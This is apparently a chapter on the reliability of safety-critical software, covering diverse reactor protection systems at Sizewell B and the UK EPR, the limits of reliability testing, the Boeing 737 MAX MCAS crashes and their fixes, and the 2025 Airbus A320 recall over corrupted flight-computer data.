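A reactor protection system compares measurements, such as the neutron flux in the core and the temperature of the coolant, with set limits. In the sequence Welbourne describes in *Safety Critical Software in Process Control and Nuclear Power*, three or four channels measure the same quantity, and each votes for a trip when its reading passes the limit. If enough channels do so, the system drops the control rods, which absorb the neutrons that keep the chain reaction going. In a pressurised water reactor such as Sizewell B, electromagnets hold the rods above the core, so the rods fall if the system cuts the current or the power fails.

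Reactor protection is about as well defined as a safety function can be, because one action, shutting the reactor down, is the right response to nearly every fault. *The use of computers in safety-critical applications* (Littlewood, Bainbridge and Bloomfield, 1998), the report of an official British study group, contrasts it with flying an aircraft, which has no safe state. Where a safe state exists, the main question is whether the safety system responds every time it is needed.

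But the reactor keeps producing heat after a trip, because the products of past fission go on decaying. Just after the trip, this heat is about 6 or 7% of the reactor's full power. For a reactor the size of Sizewell B, that is more than 200 megawatts, enough to melt the fuel if nothing carries it away. The protection system therefore also has to start pumps and operate valves, and which ones depends on what has gone wrong. In the design EDF Energy is building at Hinkley Point C, the same system can inject water into the reactor's cooling circuit and seal the containment building.

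Cutting the power does the first half of the job by dropping the rods, much as the fuse stops the conveyor motor. But it also stops an electric pump, so the second half is more like the hoist with a load in the air. Computers were attractive for two reasons. Welbourne estimates that the protection logic for a pressurised water reactor fills about 80 diagrams, and although none is very complex, conventional equipment for all of them takes up a great many cabinets. Some limits also work better if a computer continuously calculates a quantity that no instrument measures directly, such as the heat output per length of fuel.

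### Two systems at Sizewell B

Sizewell B, which started up in 1995, was the first British reactor with a computerised primary safety system. The government told Parliament that the reactor would have a computer-based primary system for all faults and a non-computerised secondary system for "the less unlikely faults" (Hansard, 1989). The secondary system uses laddics, ladder-shaped magnetic cores that carry out logic without software. Either system can shut down the reactor on its own. For the first 30 minutes after a fault appears, the operators cannot override the automatic shutdown, though they can take certain helpful steps, such as turning on extra cooling.

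Each system has four channels, and any two of them can trigger a protective action, so one faulty channel can neither cause a trip nor prevent one. If each channel has a 1% chance of failing when needed, and the channels fail independently, the chance that three or four fail together and disable the system is about four in a million. More channels would not protect against a mistake in the program, because all the channels share it. *The reliability of the Sizewell 'B' reactor protection system* (Daly and Orme, 1992) therefore limits the reliability it claims for both systems on the basis of common-cause failures, not random ones.

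Welbourne uses a target of less than one release of radioactivity in a million years from all causes combined. Some faults, such as a loss of feedwater, can happen up to ten times a year, and the protection system must respond each time. If it has a one in 10 million chance of failing each time, ten faults a year lead to one failure in a million years, so protection against the most common faults has to be about that reliable. Welbourne doubts that anyone can justify a figure better than one in 10,000 to one in 100,000 for a single system, however well made, because people make mistakes in its requirements, design and maintenance. Protection against these faults therefore needs two systems that work differently.

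The simple secondary system could be smaller because it is needed only for frequent faults. By the same arithmetic, if a fault is expected only once in 10,000 years, a single system that fails once in 1,000 demands already reduces the combined frequency to once in 10 million years.

Critics doubted both the program and the coverage of the backup. The Independent's *Doubts are voiced on Sizewell safety* (1992) reported that the government's nuclear safety advisers expected the software to contain undetected design faults and worried that the backup did not cover every possible fault. The Nuclear Installations Inspectorate, the licensing body, had asked the owner, Nuclear Electric, to consider extending the backup as a "prudent" measure. Six months later, the British Computer Society wrote an open letter to the inspectorate. *Doubts raised over safety at Sizewell* (Wilkie, 1993) reported that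 the society called it "unsatisfactory" to depend on every item in a 100,000-line program and pointed to gaps in the demonstration that the program met its specification. The society also suggested upgrading the backup.

Nuclear Electric's manager for control and instrumentation answered that the safety case did not depend on the software working perfectly. That was a fair reply for common faults, where the laddics backed up the software, but a weaker one for rare faults, which had no such backup. According to Hansard (1993), the inspectorate replied that it was already examining everything the letter raised, and Nuclear Electric saw no need to change the system.

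According to Littlewood and colleagues, the inspectorate held at the time that no analysis could predict a failure probability for software and that no form of testing was well enough established to be decisive. It therefore used a procedure for equipment that is hard to prove by the usual methods, in which the owner assembles several different kinds of evidence. The engineers reviewed the documents and the code, brought in independent assessors, and checked that the instructions stored in the machine matched the source code. Ward (1993), in *The Rigorous Retrospective Static Analysis of the Sizewell 'B' Primary Protection System*, covers the mathematical examination of the program without running it. The study group later called the exercise very expensive for "the rather modest integrity" that the regulator accepted.

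Published accounts differ on what that integrity was. The Health and Safety Executive's *Step 3 Control and Instrumentation Assessment*, a British regulatory review from 2009, gives one failure in 10,000 demands for the primary system alone, and one in 10 million for both systems together on the most frequent faults. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), one of whom had worked on the assessment, put the requirement on the primary system at no worse than one in 1,000 in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*. The regulator's figures imply one in 1,000 for the secondary system. Combined with Littlewood and Rushby's figure, that would make the pair about ten times less reliable than the regulator's account suggests, even on the generous assumption that the two fail independently.

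### How many tests it takes

The obvious way to support a claim of one in 10,000 is to run the software many times. Suppose the program fails on a fraction p of the demands the plant will make. The chance that it passes n tests in a row, drawn at random in the same proportions as real demands, is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the true failure probability is no higher than p, an engineer needs enough tests that a program as bad as p would have passed them all less than 5% of the time:

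(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≥ −ln(0.05)/p ≈ 3/p

| Claimed failure probability per demand | Tests needed with no failures |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million |

At the Darlington plant near Toronto, for example, the reactors have two computerised shutdown systems, each claimed to fail about once in 10,000 demands. Canada's regulator questioned the evidence late in the project. Welbourne reports that the engineers then ran the software against randomly generated faults and demonstrated about 10,000 successful trips. A program that failed once in 10,000 demands would pass such a test 37% of the time, so the result by itself supports the claim with only 63% confidence. At 95% confidence, it supports a failure rate of no more than three in 10,000.

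These numbers hold only if the tests resemble real accidents, few of which have ever happened, and the testers can tell a right answer from a wrong one. A single failure raises the requirement from 3/p to about 4.7/p. If the programmers then fix the fault, the count should arguably restart from zero, because Littlewood and colleagues warn that treating changed software as new is often the only safe course. They also explain why a few well-chosen tests can't replace many. A program that handles one input correctly may fail on a nearly identical one, whereas a bridge that carries 10 tonnes will usually carry 8.

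Showing that a system that runs all the time meets the IEC's limit of one dangerous failure in a billion hours would take about 3 billion hours of failure-free testing, or some 340,000 years. Even with a thousand test rigs in parallel, it would take more than three centuries. Ricky Butler and George Finelli made this argument in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). In the same year, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini examined whether other evidence could fill the gap in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, and found that it could not. By their reasoning, an observer with no prior opinion who has watched a program run for 1,000 hours without failure should give it roughly an even chance of surviving the next 1,000.

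The software at Sizewell B might have no dangerous faults at all, but there is a limit to what anyone can learn by testing it. Formal verification doesn't rely on counting test results, but it still depends on a correct specification, and Littlewood and colleagues observe that many serious faults originate in the specification. The problem extends beyond nuclear power. A research review for the Office for Nuclear Regulation, Britain's current nuclear regulator, found that other high-risk industries typically use no more advanced methods.

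### Why two programs are not enough

If testing can support a failure probability of one in 1,000 for one program, adding a second program of the same reliability would reduce the probability that both fail to one in a million, for about twice the effort, provided their failures are independent. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested that assumption in 1986.

Knight and Leveson had students at two American universities write 27 programs from one specification, each working separately. The programs had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They ran every program on a million randomly generated cases and compared the answers with those of a reference program. Six programs never failed, and the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the cases, about ten times as many as independent failures would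 have produced, and on two of those cases eight programs failed.

Algirdas Avižienis and others who had developed the method of using several program versions objected that the experiment used student programmers and a small application, and that its development process lacked the discipline the method prescribed. Knight and Leveson replied in 1990 that they had tested only whether separately written programs fail independently, and had never claimed that using several versions was useless. The objections limit what the figures can tell us about professional teams. But they don't justify multiplying two failure probabilities, which requires positive grounds for assuming independence, and the later experiments that Littlewood and Rushby cite also count against doing so.

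This result can occur even if the programmers don't copy each other, because some demands are harder than others. Suppose that neither program ever fails on 99% of demands, while each has a 10% chance of failing on the remaining 1%. Each program then fails on one demand in 1,000 overall. Even if their failures on the hard demands are independent, both fail on 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 of all demands, or one in 10,000. That is a hundred times worse than the one in a million we would get by assuming independence across all demands, though still ten times better than a single program.

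A second program is therefore worth having, but its benefit is very hard to quantify. To measure the overlap in failures, an assessor has to run both programs together and look for coincident failures. Littlewood and colleagues note that demonstrating a given reliability for the pair this way takes as many tests as demonstrating it for a single program. They call claims of extremely high reliability from independent programs "not believable".

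A hardwired backup might seem to escape because it is hardware. Littlewood and Rushby give a better reason, which is that it can be simple. They look at a pair in which channel A is complex and certain to contain faults, while channel B is so simple that it might have no design faults whatsoever. Both channels fail together only if A fails and B is imperfect. Being imperfect is a fixed property of B, unlike failing on a particular demand, so hard demands no longer tie the two events together. If an assessor knew both probabilities, the pair would fail no more often than their product:

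P(both fail) ≤ P(A fails on a demand) × P(B is imperfect)

If A fails on one demand in 1,000 and there is a 1% chance that B contains any dangerous design fault, the probability that both fail on a demand is at most one in 100,000. This bound is cautious because it assumes that an imperfect B fails whenever A does. But the assessor knows neither probability exactly, and doubts about both may have the same source. If the engineers have misunderstood the plant, both figures are too low. In *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues later extended the approach to a channel that is only nearly perfect.

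The formula doesn't require channel B to be hardwired, and Littlewood and Rushby expected both channels to become software eventually, even in reactors. The difficulty is keeping the software simple. Littlewood and colleagues remark that designers of hardwired systems know the problems complexity causes and so tend to avoid it, whereas programmers find it easy to add another function. Sizewell B's primary system, for example, tests its own hardware and manages its own spare channels, which is useful but makes the program longer.

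### The UK EPR and Olkiluoto 3

The EPR is a large pressurised water reactor of French design, and Hinkley Point C in Somerset uses the British version, the UK EPR. EDF and Areva submitted the UK EPR for assessment with control systems copied from Flamanville 3 in France. Protection relied on two computer platforms, Teleperm XS and SPPA-T2000, with no hardwired backup.

Britain's Health and Safety Executive objected in April 2009. EDF and Areva claimed one failure in 100,000 demands for the first platform and one in 10,000 for the second, and multiplied these to get one in a billion. That was a hundred times better than the claim for Sizewell B, which also had a non-computerised backup. The normal limit on claims for a single computer-based system was one in 10,000, and advisers to France's regulator recommended the same limit. The same company had originally developed both platforms and,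 as far as the Executive knew, had not developed the second to the nuclear industry's standards for protection systems.

Another problem was that less important systems could send permissions and other signals into the main protection system, whereas British practice allowed information to flow only out of it. A fault in an ordinary control computer could therefore have interfered with the safeguard meant to catch it. The reliability figure for either platform on its own does not account for this weakness.

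EDF and Areva first tried lowering the claims on paper. Their calculations showed almost no room to do so, because with more believable figures the estimated risk from the plant came close to the regulator's limits or exceeded them. The software thus needed an implausible reliability because nothing stood behind it. They then agreed to add a non-computerised safety system and to cut the claims:

| System | Claim at first | Claim after the change |
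|---|---|---|
| Teleperm XS | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| SPPA-T2000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Non-computerised backup | None | 1 in 1,000 |
| Product, if all fail independently | 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion |

The product in the last row is unchanged, but each factor is now more plausible, and so is multiplying them, because the third system shares no software with the others. Still, nobody should take one in a billion literally, because an earthquake or a fire can affect all three systems. Welbourne also points out that strict standards treat two systems as less than fully independent merely because both contain solid-state components.

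The backup has automatic functions with two-out-of-four voting, and manual controls wired directly to the switchgear of the pumps and valves for operators to use after the first 30 minutes. EDF and Areva agreed to make communication from the main protection system one-way as well, apart from exceptions justified case by case. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Design Information for Non-Computerised Safety System Required* still made the missing design details a formal issue for the companies to resolve. After its detailed assessment, the regulator concluded that the backup, the lower claims and the one-way links together dealt with its main concerns about the architecture.

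Finland's Olkiluoto 3, another EPR, played a part in this decision because its design already included a hardwired backup. British law requires a nuclear operator to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable, which means until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth. The Health and Safety Executive reasoned that a hardwired backup was evidently practicable if the Finnish plant had one. The EPR design that reached regulators in France had no such backup, though the physics of the core was the same.

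### Regulators who accept other forms of diversity

Several countries have licensed ways other than a hardwired backup to make two protection systems different. Welbourne describes 20 French plants whose protection system, SPIN, runs about 40,000 lines of code. A second computer system of a different kind backs it up for the more common faults, and the claimed failure probabilities for the two systems are one in 10,000 and one in 100. Darlington's two systems use different types of computer and different programming languages, and they shut the reactor down by different physical means. Using different physical means, which engineers call functional diversity, also protects against faults outside the computers, such as a jammed rod.

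Under its 1993 policy, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires applicants to examine each accident on the assumption that a common-cause failure has disabled the digital protection system. If the failure could disable a safety function, a different means must perform that function or another one that gives adequate protection. This can be another digital system, equipment of less than full safety grade if its quality is good enough, or manual action by an operator if there is time. The control room must also have displays and manual controls that are independent of the safety computers. In 2023 the Commission widened the policy so that applicants may also use risk estimates to justify their approach, including measures other than diversity.

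The American policy has the advantage of starting from accidents and requiring whatever is needed to survive them. A hardwired backup that covers the wrong accidents would fail such an analysis. But the policy leaves more to judgement about how different two digital systems are, and Knight and Leveson's result makes that difference hard to quantify. In practice the American AP1000 reactor also has a hardware-based backup, and the British regulator cited it alongside Olkiluoto 3.

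The word "hardware" is becoming less useful in reactor protection. For a British version of another reactor, the ABWR, the designers proposed a primary protection system built from FPGAs, chips whose circuits engineers configure from design files after manufacture. An FPGA may run no program, but the Office for Nuclear Regulation still planned to examine the quality of its development, as it would for software. It also planned to follow up on the separate hardwired system.

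### What a hardwired backup costs

The main drawback of a simple backup is that it does less. At Sizewell B it covers only the more frequent faults, and it lacks the calculated limits that let a computer detect trouble earlier. The British Computer Society wanted it extended, but that would have made it more complex, and its simplicity is the best argument for having it.

Simple parts can also fail, sometimes unnoticed. Littlewood and colleagues cite the record of Canada's CANDU reactors, among the first to use computers in their trip logic. Over 288 computer-years of operation, every computer failure was safe because it made a trip more likely. Among the conventional parts of the same systems, about one failure in four was potentially unsafe. The computers did better because they constantly tested themselves, whereas a stuck relay can go undetected until somebody tests it. The record covers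 random failures far better than design faults, which may not show up for years until the right conditions occur, but it is evidence that hardwired parts are not safer in every respect.

Old parts are also a problem for the owner. *Evaluation of selected digital Instrumentation & Control architectures for nuclear power plants*, a South African thesis, notes that earlier plants have problems with ageing and obsolete analogue components. A reactor may run for 60 years, and by then few manufacturers will still make the same magnetic cores. Redesigning the backup around modern parts then brings back some of the complexity the backup was meant to avoid.

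A second system that can trip the reactor by itself can also trip it unnecessarily. If each system causes one unnecessary trip every 20 years, the pair causes one every 10 years. An unnecessary trip interrupts electricity production and carries some risk, since the reactor then depends on its cooling equipment to remove the decay heat. Requiring both systems to agree would remove most unnecessary trips, but then a failure in either system could block a necessary one.

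The last weakness is that both systems often get the temperature or pressure at which they act from the same analysis of the plant. If the analysts set the safe temperature ten degrees too high, a laddic and a microprocessor will both act too late. It helps if, for example, one system trips on temperature and the other on pressure, but the limits for both may still come from one faulty model of the core. In a footnote, the study group wondered how well justified the usual claims of independence are for systems with no software in them.

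## The Boeing 737 MAX: automatic trim and the switches that cut it off

Unlike a reactor, an airliner cannot be shut down in mid-operation, so if part of its automation goes wrong, the pilots have to switch that part off and keep flying. The Boeing 737 MAX had switches that cut off its automatic trim. The crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 used them in March 2019, after software had twice pushed the nose down, but the aircraft still crashed. That crash and the loss of Lion Air flight 610 the previous October killed 346 people in total.

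The software was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). On both flights it broadly worked as its designers had specified, responding to a false reading from one sensor.

### Why the aircraft had MCAS

In 2011, Boeing decided to fit new engines to its existing 737 to compete with a more efficient Airbus. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), an investigation by the committee's Democratic staff, explains that the old engines hung only 17 inches above the ground, so larger ones would not fit in the same place. Boeing mounted the new engines further forward and higher up. At a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, engine thrust now tended to push the nose up further. That brought the aircraft closer to a stall, in which the wings lose lift. In a steep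 test turn, pilots also felt the control column slacken, although the rules required a smooth force.

Boeing first considered a physical remedy, small metal vanes on the wings, but they did not work well enough, so it used MCAS instead. This software ran in the flight control computer and lowered the nose by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Pilots adjust the same surface to trim the aircraft, so that it holds its attitude without constant pressure on the column.

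Using software to improve the aircraft's handling was not reckless in itself, but the danger grew when the requirement changed. According to the Seattle Times's 2019 history of the system, MCAS at first activated only in high-speed turns, when both the angle of attack and the g-force were high, and it moved the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. Boeing then found that the aircraft also needed MCAS at low speed. It raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, because the stabiliser has less effect in slower air, and dropped the g-force condition, because a slow approach to a stall produces no high g-force. Dropping that condition removed an AND gate from the fault tree, so one faulty sensor could now activate MCAS.

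The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by a panel from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), NASA and nine other aviation authorities, found that the hazard assessments were not consistently updated to reflect such changes. The pilots' manual was not kept up to date either. The House Committee found that Boeing's managers approved the stronger MCAS on 30 March 2016, and that within hours the company asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the manual, and the FAA agreed.

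### One sensor and a repeating command

Every MAX has a vane on each side of the nose to measure the angle of attack, but MCAS used only one at a time. If that vane read too high while the flaps were up and the autopilot was off, MCAS turned the stabiliser nose-down at 0.27 degrees per second for up to about nine seconds. A pilot could reverse this with thumb switches on the control column, which drive the same motor. But if the vane still read too high five seconds after the pilot released the switches, MCAS could turn the stabiliser another 2.5 degrees nose-down.

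Boeing had limited how far each command could move the stabiliser, but not how far repeated commands could move it in total. If a pilot reverses 2 degrees of each 2.5-degree command, the stabiliser ends each cycle half a degree further nose-down. After five cycles, it has moved as far as one uncorrected command would move it.

On the Lion Air aircraft, mechanics had installed a badly calibrated replacement vane that read about 21 degrees too high. The trouble began on the next flight, from Bali to Jakarta, but the crew, helped by a third pilot in the cockpit, moved the cutout switches, trimmed by hand and landed safely. KNKT's *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019), from Indonesia's accident investigators, found that the defect log entry after that flight was incomplete and that nobody corrected the fault.

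The next morning, a different captain countered MCAS more than 20 times and kept the aircraft under control. He then handed over to the first officer, who pressed the thumb switches more briefly, and the aircraft dived into the Java Sea 13 minutes after takeoff. Neither pilot used the cutout switches, and neither had been told that MCAS existed. Euronews (2019) reported that investigators blamed design flaws, inadequate training and maintenance problems.

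### Correct code with a dangerous specification

Investigators did not trace either crash to a coding error in MCAS. Because of a software mistake elsewhere in the aircraft, the alert that warned pilots when the two vanes disagreed worked only if the airline had bought an optional display, which most of the fleet lacked. A working alert might have helped the Lion Air crew or the mechanics, but it would not have stopped MCAS.

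Formal verification would therefore have made little difference. It could have proved that MCAS moves the stabiliser only when the vane reads above the threshold, the flaps are up and the autopilot is off, and never by more than 2.5 degrees at a time, but MCAS could have met all these conditions on both flights.

The House Committee found that MCAS broke Boeing's own design requirements that it "not interfere with dive recovery" and that it have no objectionable interaction with the pilots' flying. Trying to prove that MCAS met those requirements could have exposed the problem, but someone would first have had to define "objectionable" mathematically, and the proof would have had to allow for a faulty vane. If it had assumed an accurate vane, MCAS might well have passed, because with true readings it lowers the nose only when the angle of attack really is high. Asking when a nose-down command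 would be hazardous, as analysts do in STPA, exposes the problem sooner.

The FAA's certification process also drew attention away from the vane. For a new version of an old aircraft, the rules covered the changes and whatever the changes affected. The Joint Authorities Technical Review points out that the vanes were the same as on the previous 737 and that MCAS did not affect them. The vanes did affect MCAS, but the rules did not require an assessment of how unchanged parts affected new ones. The panel recommended adding that requirement.

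### What the cutout switches did

Two switches on the console between the pilots cut the power to the stabiliser's motor. Like the conveyor's fuse, they work whatever the software commands. On the previous generation of 737, one switch disconnected the pilots' thumb switches and the other disconnected the computer, so a pilot could stop the automatic commands and still use the motor. On the MAX, Boeing wired the console switches so that either one disconnected both the thumb switches and the computer.

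Boeing argued in its defence that its checklist had always told pilots to move both switches. This is fair, since a crew following the checklist on the older aircraft would also have lost the motor. But with the new wiring, no checklist could have let pilots keep the motor while cutting off the automatic trim.

Boeing gave up a second hardware protection. On earlier 737s, pulling back on the column stopped any automatic nose-down trim. MCAS had to work while the pilot was pulling back, as in a steep turn, so Boeing disabled this protection while MCAS was active. Pulling back is a pilot's natural reaction to a dropping nose, but it no longer stopped MCAS from trimming the nose down.

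After the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered airlines to give pilots instructions for a stabiliser that moves by itself, including use of the cutout switches. Ethiopia's preliminary accident report (2019) gives the timing on flight 302. Its left vane had jumped to about 75 degrees shortly after takeoff. The stabiliser's setting is in units, and a lower number means more nose-down:

| Time since MCAS first acted | What happened | Stabiliser setting |
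|---|---|---|
| 0 s | MCAS turns the stabiliser for 9 seconds | 4.6 to 2.1 |
| 12 s | Pilot trims nose-up | 2.1 to 2.4 |
| 20 s | MCAS acts again | 2.4 to 0.4 |
| 28 s | Pilot trims nose-up | 0.4 to 2.3 |
| 35 s | First officer calls for the cutout switches | 2.3 |
| 41 s | MCAS gives another command, but the motor has no power | 2.3 |
| 1 min 54 s | First officer says that trimming by hand isn't working | Between 2.3 and 2.1 |
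| 3 min 11 s | Two short presses of the thumb switches move the stabiliser | 2.1 to 2.3 |
| 3 min 20 s | MCAS acts again | 2.3 to 1.0 |

The switches worked, as the entry at 41 seconds shows. But they froze the stabiliser about halfway between its original setting and full nose-down. After that, the pilots could move it only with a hand wheel beside the console, connected to the stabiliser by cables.

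At high speed the wheel was very hard to turn. The pilots were pulling back hard on the column to hold the nose up, which added load to the mechanism that the wheel had to move. The force of the air also rises with the square of the speed, so it nearly doubles between 250 and 340 knots, the aircraft's maximum operating speed, which flight 302 exceeded. Older 737 manuals described a procedure in which the pilots briefly let go of the column to remove that extra load and turn the wheel while the nose drops, but flight 302 was too close to the ground to use it.

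The crew apparently turned the power back on so they could use the trim motor, but this also let MCAS use it again. The aircraft hit the ground less than half a minute after the last trim command. Investigators still disagree about why the vane failed. The Ethiopian authorities blamed an electrical fault, while the American and French investigators thought a bird strike was more likely.

The crew could have made the wheel easier to turn by flying more slowly, but they left the engines at takeoff thrust. They could also have used the thumb switches to bring the stabiliser all the way back before cutting the power. The FAA's instructions mentioned this only as something pilots *can* do. The off-switch therefore depended on the crew acting in a particular order and at a suitable speed, while a stall warning continuously shook the column.

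The conveyor motor was safe when switched off, but a stabiliser without power stayed wherever the last command had left it, and that position could be deadly. A cutout that stopped only the computer would have let the pilots use the motor to move the stabiliser back. Such a switch would be slightly more complicated than one that cuts off both the computer and the motor, and the older 737 already had it.

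### Four seconds

American rules sort airliner failures by how bad their effects would be. A "major" failure may happen no more than about once in 100,000 flight hours, a "hazardous" one once in 10 million, and a "catastrophic" one once in a billion. No single fault may cause a catastrophic failure. Boeing rated an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as major, which let the system rely on one vane.

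The rating depended on how quickly pilots would respond, and Boeing's documents put a typical reaction at about four seconds. At 0.27 degrees per second, MCAS moves the stabiliser 1.1 degrees in four seconds and reaches its full 2.5 degrees within ten. The House Committee found that in 2012, years before Boeing strengthened MCAS, a company test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and judged the result "catastrophic". Boeing did not tell the FAA, the airlines or their pilots about this test result.

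Six extra seconds could therefore move the same failure from major to catastrophic and make reliance on a single vane unacceptable. It would have been sensible to test such a sensitive rating on ordinary crews under realistic conditions, but the NTSB noted in 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests had reproduced only the stabiliser's movement. A real vane failure also set off the stall warning and produced conflicting speed and altitude readings, so pilots had to work out which problem to deal with first. The Joint Authorities Technical Review adds that no one designed tests of MCAS around human factors, the study of how people work with machines.

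Boeing had also assumed, following FAA guidance, that pilots would immediately trim away heavy forces on the column. The panel concluded that the crews had not done so. That seems a little unfair to the Lion Air captain, who trimmed repeatedly and kept control for several minutes. Boeing needed him to recognise a pattern in a system he had never heard of and then cut its power.

One of the three crews that faced the fault landed safely, so the assumption that crews would respond correctly wasn't absurd, but it was far too optimistic for a design with no other safeguard. An FAA risk assessment made after the Lion Air crash assumed that 99 crews in 100 would respond correctly, and still projected about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if the design stayed the same. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix.

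In its covering letter, the panel says designers should remove hazards where they can, "minimizing reliance on pilot action as primary means of risk mitigation". The pilot had been the primary safeguard against an unwanted MCAS command.

### The repairs

The FAA (2021) put the single vane and the repeated commands at the top of its list of safety issues, and the new software addresses both. As Boeing announced in 2019, MCAS now acts only if the two vanes' readings agree, and only once in response to a false reading. Boeing also limited how far MCAS can move the stabiliser, so that the pilots can always overcome it by pulling on the column. The aircraft's two flight computers now also check each other, which protects against corrupted data inside one of them.

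If the vanes disagree by too much, the repaired software turns MCAS off for the rest of the flight, without waiting for a pilot to diagnose the fault. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) had its pilots fly the MAX with MCAS off and found the aircraft stable. Switching MCAS off is therefore a safe response, provided it happens before the stabiliser has moved far.

Nearly all of this repair is software. MCAS could have compared two vanes from the beginning, as the version on Boeing's KC-46 military tanker did. The limit on the stabiliser's movement is the most general of these protections, because it also helps when both vanes are wrong in the same way.

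### A third source of data

Comparing two vanes can show that one is wrong, but not which one. The computers can turn MCAS off without identifying the faulty vane, but pilots still have to decide which airspeed and altitude readings to believe, because those readings depend partly on the vanes. EASA wanted a third source of angle-of-attack data and, according to Aviation Week's *Boeing Jump-Starts 737 MAX Angle-Of-Attack System Retrofits*, made it part of its agreement to let the MAX fly again. Canada's regulator asked for a simpler change, a switch to silence false stall warnings.

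The obvious third source is another vane, which lets the computers take a majority vote, but the vote can pick the wrong value if the same cause affects two vanes. In 2014, two of the three vanes on a Lufthansa Airbus A321 froze at similar angles. The computers rejected the correct vane and pushed the nose down, and the crew recovered only after turning off some of the computers that supplied the data.

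Boeing chose to add software instead. Boeing's *Key 737 MAX upgrade to ease pilot workload* (2026) describes five monitors that check whether each vane moves as it physically should. As the nose lifts at takeoff, for example, a healthy vane swings briefly to a high angle, and it should settle near zero once the aircraft has gained speed. After a bird strike, a vane may jump to a very high angle and lose the current that heats it. A monitor that detects such a fault blocks the vane's reading or replaces it with a default value, and the pilots see which vane has failed.

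The monitors check the existing vanes and do not add another, so they are a third source only in a loose sense. They can still catch failures that a vote would miss, such as two vanes stuck at the same wrong angle during takeoff. Boeing's engineers searched several million flight records and say that the monitors would have caught every vane failure they found. That is encouraging, though it comes from the manufacturer and concerns failures that had already happened. Boeing gives no false-alarm rate. It has also fitted the switch that Canada wanted, which its engineers describe as a manual backup in case the monitors miss a fault.

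In December 2022, the US Congress required these changes on older MAX aircraft too. Two new versions, the 737-7 and 737-10, were about to fall under a law that required a more modern system of cockpit alerts. Aviation Week's *New Federal Law Mandates Safety System Upgrades For 737 MAX* reported that lawmakers exempted them and in return required the monitoring system and the means to silence false warnings across the whole MAX fleet, at Boeing's expense. The FAA's *Implementation of Required Safety Enhancements on Boeing 737 MAX Airplanes* (2025) explains that the deadlines run from the approval of the 737-10, so every delay to that aircraft also delayed the safety upgrade for the others.

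The FAA approved the 737-7 on 3 August 2026 and the 737-10 on 20 October. The second approval triggered the upgrade requirements for the rest of the MAX fleet, according to *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* (Ryan, 2026). Boeing had already been building new aircraft with the necessary wiring. *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX-10, Triggering Safety Upgrade Deadlines* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives the dates for American aircraft. From 20 October 2027, the FAA may not certify a newly built MAX unless its design includes the upgrade, and from 20 October 2029, no US-registered MAX may fly without it. Until the 2029 deadline, American airlines may keep flying older aircraft that have the repaired MCAS but not the new monitors.

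## The Airbus A320 recall of 2025: corrupted data in a flight computer

About 6,000 Airbus A320-family jets were recalled in November 2025 because of bad data suspected to come from the flight computer itself, unlike MCAS's false readings, which came from a vane on the outside of the aircraft. Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation could corrupt data that the flight controls needed. Airlines had to change the computers' software or replace the computers before the aircraft could carry passengers again. Investigators have not confirmed that radiation caused the bad data.

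### The flight and the recall

On 30 October 2025, JetBlue flight 1230 was cruising from Cancún to Newark at 35,000 feet in smooth air when its nose dropped without a command from the pilots. The aircraft lost about 100 feet, according to the NTSB's preliminary account, reproduced by the independent archive NTSB Reports (2025). Of the 124 people on board, four flight attendants and 18 passengers had minor injuries. The pitch-down lasted 4 or 5 seconds before the autopilot corrected it, according to *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, a notice from BEA, France's accident investigators. The crew diverted to Tampa.

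The suspected cause was one of the aircraft's two elevator and aileron computers (ELACs). ELACs turn commands from the pilots or autopilot into movements of the elevators, which raise and lower the nose, and the ailerons, which roll the aircraft. AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025, inflight upset causes injuries* quotes JetBlue's report to the FAA, which records a pitch fault in ELAC 2. Mechanics replaced that computer after flight recorder data pointed to it.

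Four weeks later, Airbus' *Removal of ELAC B L104* (2025) told airlines that ELAC B computers were vulnerable to solar flares when running software version L104. In the worst case, the elevators could move without a command and overload the aircraft's structure. The same day, EASA's *AD 2025-0268-E* (2025) made Airbus' remedy compulsory. It required airlines to return to version L103+ before the next flight, but allowed each aircraft up to three flights without passengers to reach a workshop. FAA (2026) confirms a matching American order.

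The figure of about 6,000 jets comes from Fortune's *Airbus warns A320 fleet needs software fix after incident* (2025). Three days after the alert, Airbus said that airlines had modified most of them, according to TodoAlicante's *Airbus Resolves Issue Detected in A320 Family* (2025). *Solar radiation corrupts flight control data on 6000 A320 jets*, from the investors' site Parameter, reports that fewer than 100 remained.

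### How a particle changes a number

Cosmic rays from outside the solar system constantly strike the upper atmosphere, and the Sun occasionally adds bursts of particles. The collisions produce neutrons, which are more common at cruising altitude than on the ground because there is less air above to absorb them. If a neutron hits a silicon atom in a chip, the fragments leave a trail of electric charge. Enough charge in one memory cell can flip the stored bit from 0 to 1 or 1 to 0.

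Engineers call this a single-event upset. It leaves no damage, and the cell works normally the next time the computer writes to it. Chips that resist radiation exist, but *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* (Daniels, 2026) explains that airliners don't use them because they are bigger, heavier and slower, and need more power. Designers instead accept that bits will flip and try to stop the flips from affecting the aircraft.

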